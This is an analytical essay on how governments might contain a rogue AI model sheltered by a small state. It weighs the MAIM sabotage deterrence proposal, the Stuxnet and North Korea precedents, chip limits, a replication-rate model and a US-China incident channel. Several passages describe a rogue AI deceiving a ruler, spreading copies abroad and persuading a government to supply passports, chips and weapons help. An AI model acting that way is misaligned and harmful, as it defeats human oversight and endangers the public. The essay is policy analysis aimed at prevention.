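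Nuclear weapons protect a state better than the law does. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with an enormous lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The leading country could never test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons around and keep its command systems off networks.

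A simple calculation shows how little a stronger model changes the decision. Let p be the chance that the system really is out of control, s the chance that a strike would stop it, H the harm it would otherwise do, and C the expected cost of striking, including the risk of war. A strike makes sense only if

p × s × H > C

If p is 30 per cent and s is 50 per cent, the harm has to be more than 6.7 times the cost, C. A defender with much better technology might raise s to 100 per cent, which would lower the multiple to 3.3. But p depends mostly on information from inside the other country, and C depends on how its government would retaliate.

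### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The best-known proposal for dealing with dangerous AI in another country is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could dominate all the others, so its rivals would rather sabotage its project than let it finish. Knowing this, each state has a reason to hold back. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

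Under the proposal, a state that sees a rival's project becoming dangerous climbs an escalation ladder. It starts with covert sabotage, moves on to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres, and may finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human help, as its main example of a red line, an activity that would justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about the recursion partly because the state that started it might lose control of the result, which would threaten even its allies.

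The paper also calls for nonproliferation. States would track advanced chips, stop smugglers and guard model weights to keep both chips and weights from rogue actors. Since Kimi K3's weights are already public, only chip controls could help in this case.

Critics have focused on how a state would detect a dangerous project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor indicators of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much as hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed far less computing power than its American rivals. A government that watched only hardware could miss a real danger, or mistake a new commercial cloud service for a superintelligence project and attack it. Fear of a surprise might also push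 each side to strike first.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the plan for improving detection is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but the threat is only credible if they can already detect the activity they want to punish. To detect it, they need the inspections.

Red lines are also hard to draw when progress is gradual. Wildeford and Delaney compare this with "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify a response. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer line, because everyone can recognise a missile launch.

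They also worry about escalation. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American project. RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make a different objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that stopping a project leaves a state about as badly off as having it sabotaged. A determined state may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

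Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice and disrupt it. They also think red lines can be somewhat vague. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. If a state ignores every warning, the early, milder attacks will at least have slowed it down and revealed its intentions.

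These are reasonable answers for a contest between the United States and China. They work much less well when a small state shelters a rogue copy of Kimi K3, for three reasons.

- The state never crosses the red line. It has downloaded a finished model and has no fleet of AIs developing the next one.
- The hardware is easy to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on frontier data centres being too large and hot to bury. Kimi K3 needs a few dozen processors, which would fit in a basement.
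- The threat is addressed to someone who may be unable to comply. A ruler who has lost control can't order the system to stop, and a ruler who trusts it may ask it how to respond to the sabotage.

The paper's argument fits this case badly. A commenter defending the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article writes that states have a reason to sabotage a rival if the capability gap is large or if they think the rival is likely to lose control. A weak state is behind, so the gap gives nobody a reason to attack it. That leaves only the risk of losing control, which outsiders would find very hard to judge.

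Deterrence could still help before a government loses control of its AI. A government that expects other states to destroy its processors if its AI attacks foreign networks might supervise the AI more closely or decide not to connect it to outside networks. But the same threat gives a government that has already lost control a reason to hide the loss.

### Stuxnet

Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The best-known sabotage in that campaign was Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, changing the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The plant had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a contractor's USB stick.

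MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected, which is consistent with outside estimates of about 1,000 machines out of 9,000. Officials in the Obama administration thought Stuxnet and related sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts doubted the delay was that long, because Iran soon replaced the broken machines and kept enriching more uranium. The United States and Israel bombed Natanz in June 2025, about fifteen years after Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges there.

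If frontier ability doubled every four months and the sheltered system didn't improve, an 18-month delay would multiply the defenders' advantage by about 23. But an attack on software probably wouldn't cause such a long delay. Iran had to build new centrifuges, whereas a state that lost its copies of a model could restore them from a backup or download them again within a day. MIRI makes the same point about laboratories, which can return to the last version saved before the sabotage. Defenders would have to destroy the processors to delay the system that long.

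The attackers also knew far more about Natanz than anybody would know about a hidden AI. International inspectors visited the plant and published how many centrifuges it had, and the attackers reportedly practised on machines of the same design. And the centrifuges couldn't look for an intruder or move somewhere else. Even with these advantages, the attackers failed to confine Stuxnet to Natanz, and it infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran.

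### North Korea

The United States reportedly tried a similar worm on North Korea's nuclear programme but could not get it onto the isolated computers it needed to infect. In 1994 the Clinton administration had drawn up plans to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, but a war would probably have killed huge numbers of people, partly because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

The two governments made a deal instead. North Korea stopped producing plutonium at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, several times longer than the highest estimate of the delay Stuxnet caused. But North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment during the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002, and the country tested a bomb in 2006. By 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

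The United States was far stronger than North Korea throughout, but it could not stop North Korea's nuclear programme by any means it was willing to use. This is strong evidence against the premise that defenders can reach a rogue system wherever it runs.

North Korea's bombs have done little direct harm, though, because its leaders control them and want to survive. A rogue AI might act without orders and might not be deterred by threats against the country, so the United States could not rely on containing it for decades. The AI is easier to deal with in one respect, because North Korea has its own uranium and built its own reactor but can't make the processors that a near-frontier model needs.

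### Reasons to think the danger stays limited

A state's supply of processors limits how much work its AI can do. A state with 1,000 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, could run at most 28 copies of Kimi K3, whose weights fill 35 processors, or 100 copies of GLM-5.3. Each copy can serve many agents at once, but all the agents share the computing power of those 1,000 processors. A defender with a million processors has a thousand times as much computing power and a better model.

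Getting more chips is difficult even for China. Bessent describes China's own chip industry as probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department also tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. But the controls don't stop every chip, and American officials are investigating possible smuggling, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. One copy of Kimi K3 needs only 35 processors, far fewer than a company would have to smuggle to train a frontier model. The controls therefore do more to limit the size of a rogue population than to prevent one.

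The system's attacks would also have to leave the country through networks that other people run. North Korea has only a few links to the global internet, and in December 2014 it lost its connection for several hours. Neighbours could watch or cut such links from outside the country, which would help but might not stop every attack. In February 2025, according to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The country's few links did not prevent the theft, though North Korea also sends hackers to live abroad, where they can use other networks.

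The best protection may be the rulers' interest in keeping power. No dictator wants an AI system in his country competing with him for control. He can cut off its electricity, send soldiers to remove the processors and question the engineers, all without a warrant. If he understands the danger, he can solve the problem more easily than the United States can.

But the leader has to understand the threat first. His officials may be afraid to tell him that the system he praised last month is deceiving him. They may also be using other copies of the same model to check its work. Even OpenAI's investigators could not rely on an AI's summaries of what other agents had done, and a small state's security service would probably do worse. By the time the service noticed the problem, the system might be running the payroll, the cameras and the border posts, and switching it off would disrupt all three.

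### What the system gains from a state

Shelter gives a rogue system a base from which it can start again. If each copy abroad makes an average of 0.8 new copies before it is removed (R = 0.8 in the earlier model), one copy leads to an average of five, including itself (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)), before its line ends. A base that sent out 100 copies a week would leave other countries with about 500 to remove each week for as long as it survived. If they improved their defences until R was 0.5, they would still have about 200 to remove each week.

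These numbers also support the view that the danger stays limited. As long as R is below 1 abroad, the base causes a steady nuisance rather than a growing epidemic, and better defences reduce that nuisance. Once R is above 1, the base matters much less, because the population outside would grow without it. Ordinary companies' defences could matter more than whether anyone can reach the base.

A base is also useful to a system that is in no hurry. It could download better open-weight models as they came out, collect more processors and wait for a flaw it could exploit.

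A state can also supply things that are hard for software to get. In AISI's replication tests, the models failed the identity check completely. A government can issue real passports, register companies and open bank accounts. It can also order chips through an embassy and employ people to do physical work. The system could get all this help without stealing if it persuaded the rulers that providing it served the national interest.

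The most serious possibility is that the state helps the system with weapons. Fearon expects advanced AI to do more damage by helping individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction than by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. Such groups have to obtain laboratories, materials and trained staff, and a state may already have all three. A pathogen from a state's biological weapons programme would be a threshold harm. Few weak states are likely to have such a programme and also put an untested AI in charge of it, but the stronger-defender argument gives little reassurance if one does.

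Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement would not bind a third country in any case. Requiring a human to approve each attack also gives little protection if that person believes whatever the system tells them.

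### Shared safeguards

Other governments could help a state keep control without entering its data centres, by giving it monitoring software, tests for hidden copies and instructions for a safe shutdown. The United States did something similar after 2001, when it spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons, though Pakistan kept American officials away from the sensitive sites. Pakistan accepted the help because it feared losing them to terrorists and did not have to reveal where the weapons were.

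A government might refuse a rival's monitoring software for fear of a hidden back door, which would be a sensible suspicion after Stuxnet. Software with public source code would be easier to accept. Chip suppliers could also require buyers to use agreed safeguards and report incidents. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a similar arrangement, in which a cartel of leading states and companies sets common standards and rewards members for following them. They think ordinary arms control suits AI badly because the military and civilian versions look the same and inspectors would have to pry into a country's secrets. A state sheltering a misaligned system might stay outside the cartel, but it would then find chips harder to buy.

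Two further proposals from RAND depend less on the state's cooperation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Both proposals address a race between great powers, but resilience is better suited than sabotage to the case of a sheltered system, because nobody has to find the system or cross a border. Reassurance helps too, since a ruler is more likely to report a problem if he doesn't expect to be attacked in response.

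### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have discussed an emergency line for AI for several years. At their first official talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in the talks until spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

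On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed this the next day, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

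In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then need a common threshold for telling each other, and technical staff to run the channel. He suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could be one trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, much of the Hugging Face break-in might have gone unreported, though it was the kind of early sign that would be most useful.

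On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the Shenzhen summit the following week to advance the wider dialogue, including exchanges on how to test models before release. After the summit he reported the understanding on military AI, but there is no record of him saying that the channel had opened. At the end of November the channel was still an agreement, with no published procedure.

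Even a working channel would connect only Washington and Beijing, not the state sheltering the system. The channel could still prevent the worst misunderstanding in RAND's exercise, where players who blamed China for a rogue AI's attack prepared for conflict with China. If the attacks came from a third country, each government could tell the other what it had seen and deny responsibility. The other might not believe the denial, but the two could compare evidence before either retaliated.

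China might also be able to persuade a government that would never listen to the United States. North Korea depends on China for most of its trade and much of its connection to the internet, so it would take a warning from Beijing more seriously than an American one. But Beijing would have to know about the danger, believe it, and care more about the AI than about embarrassing its neighbour.
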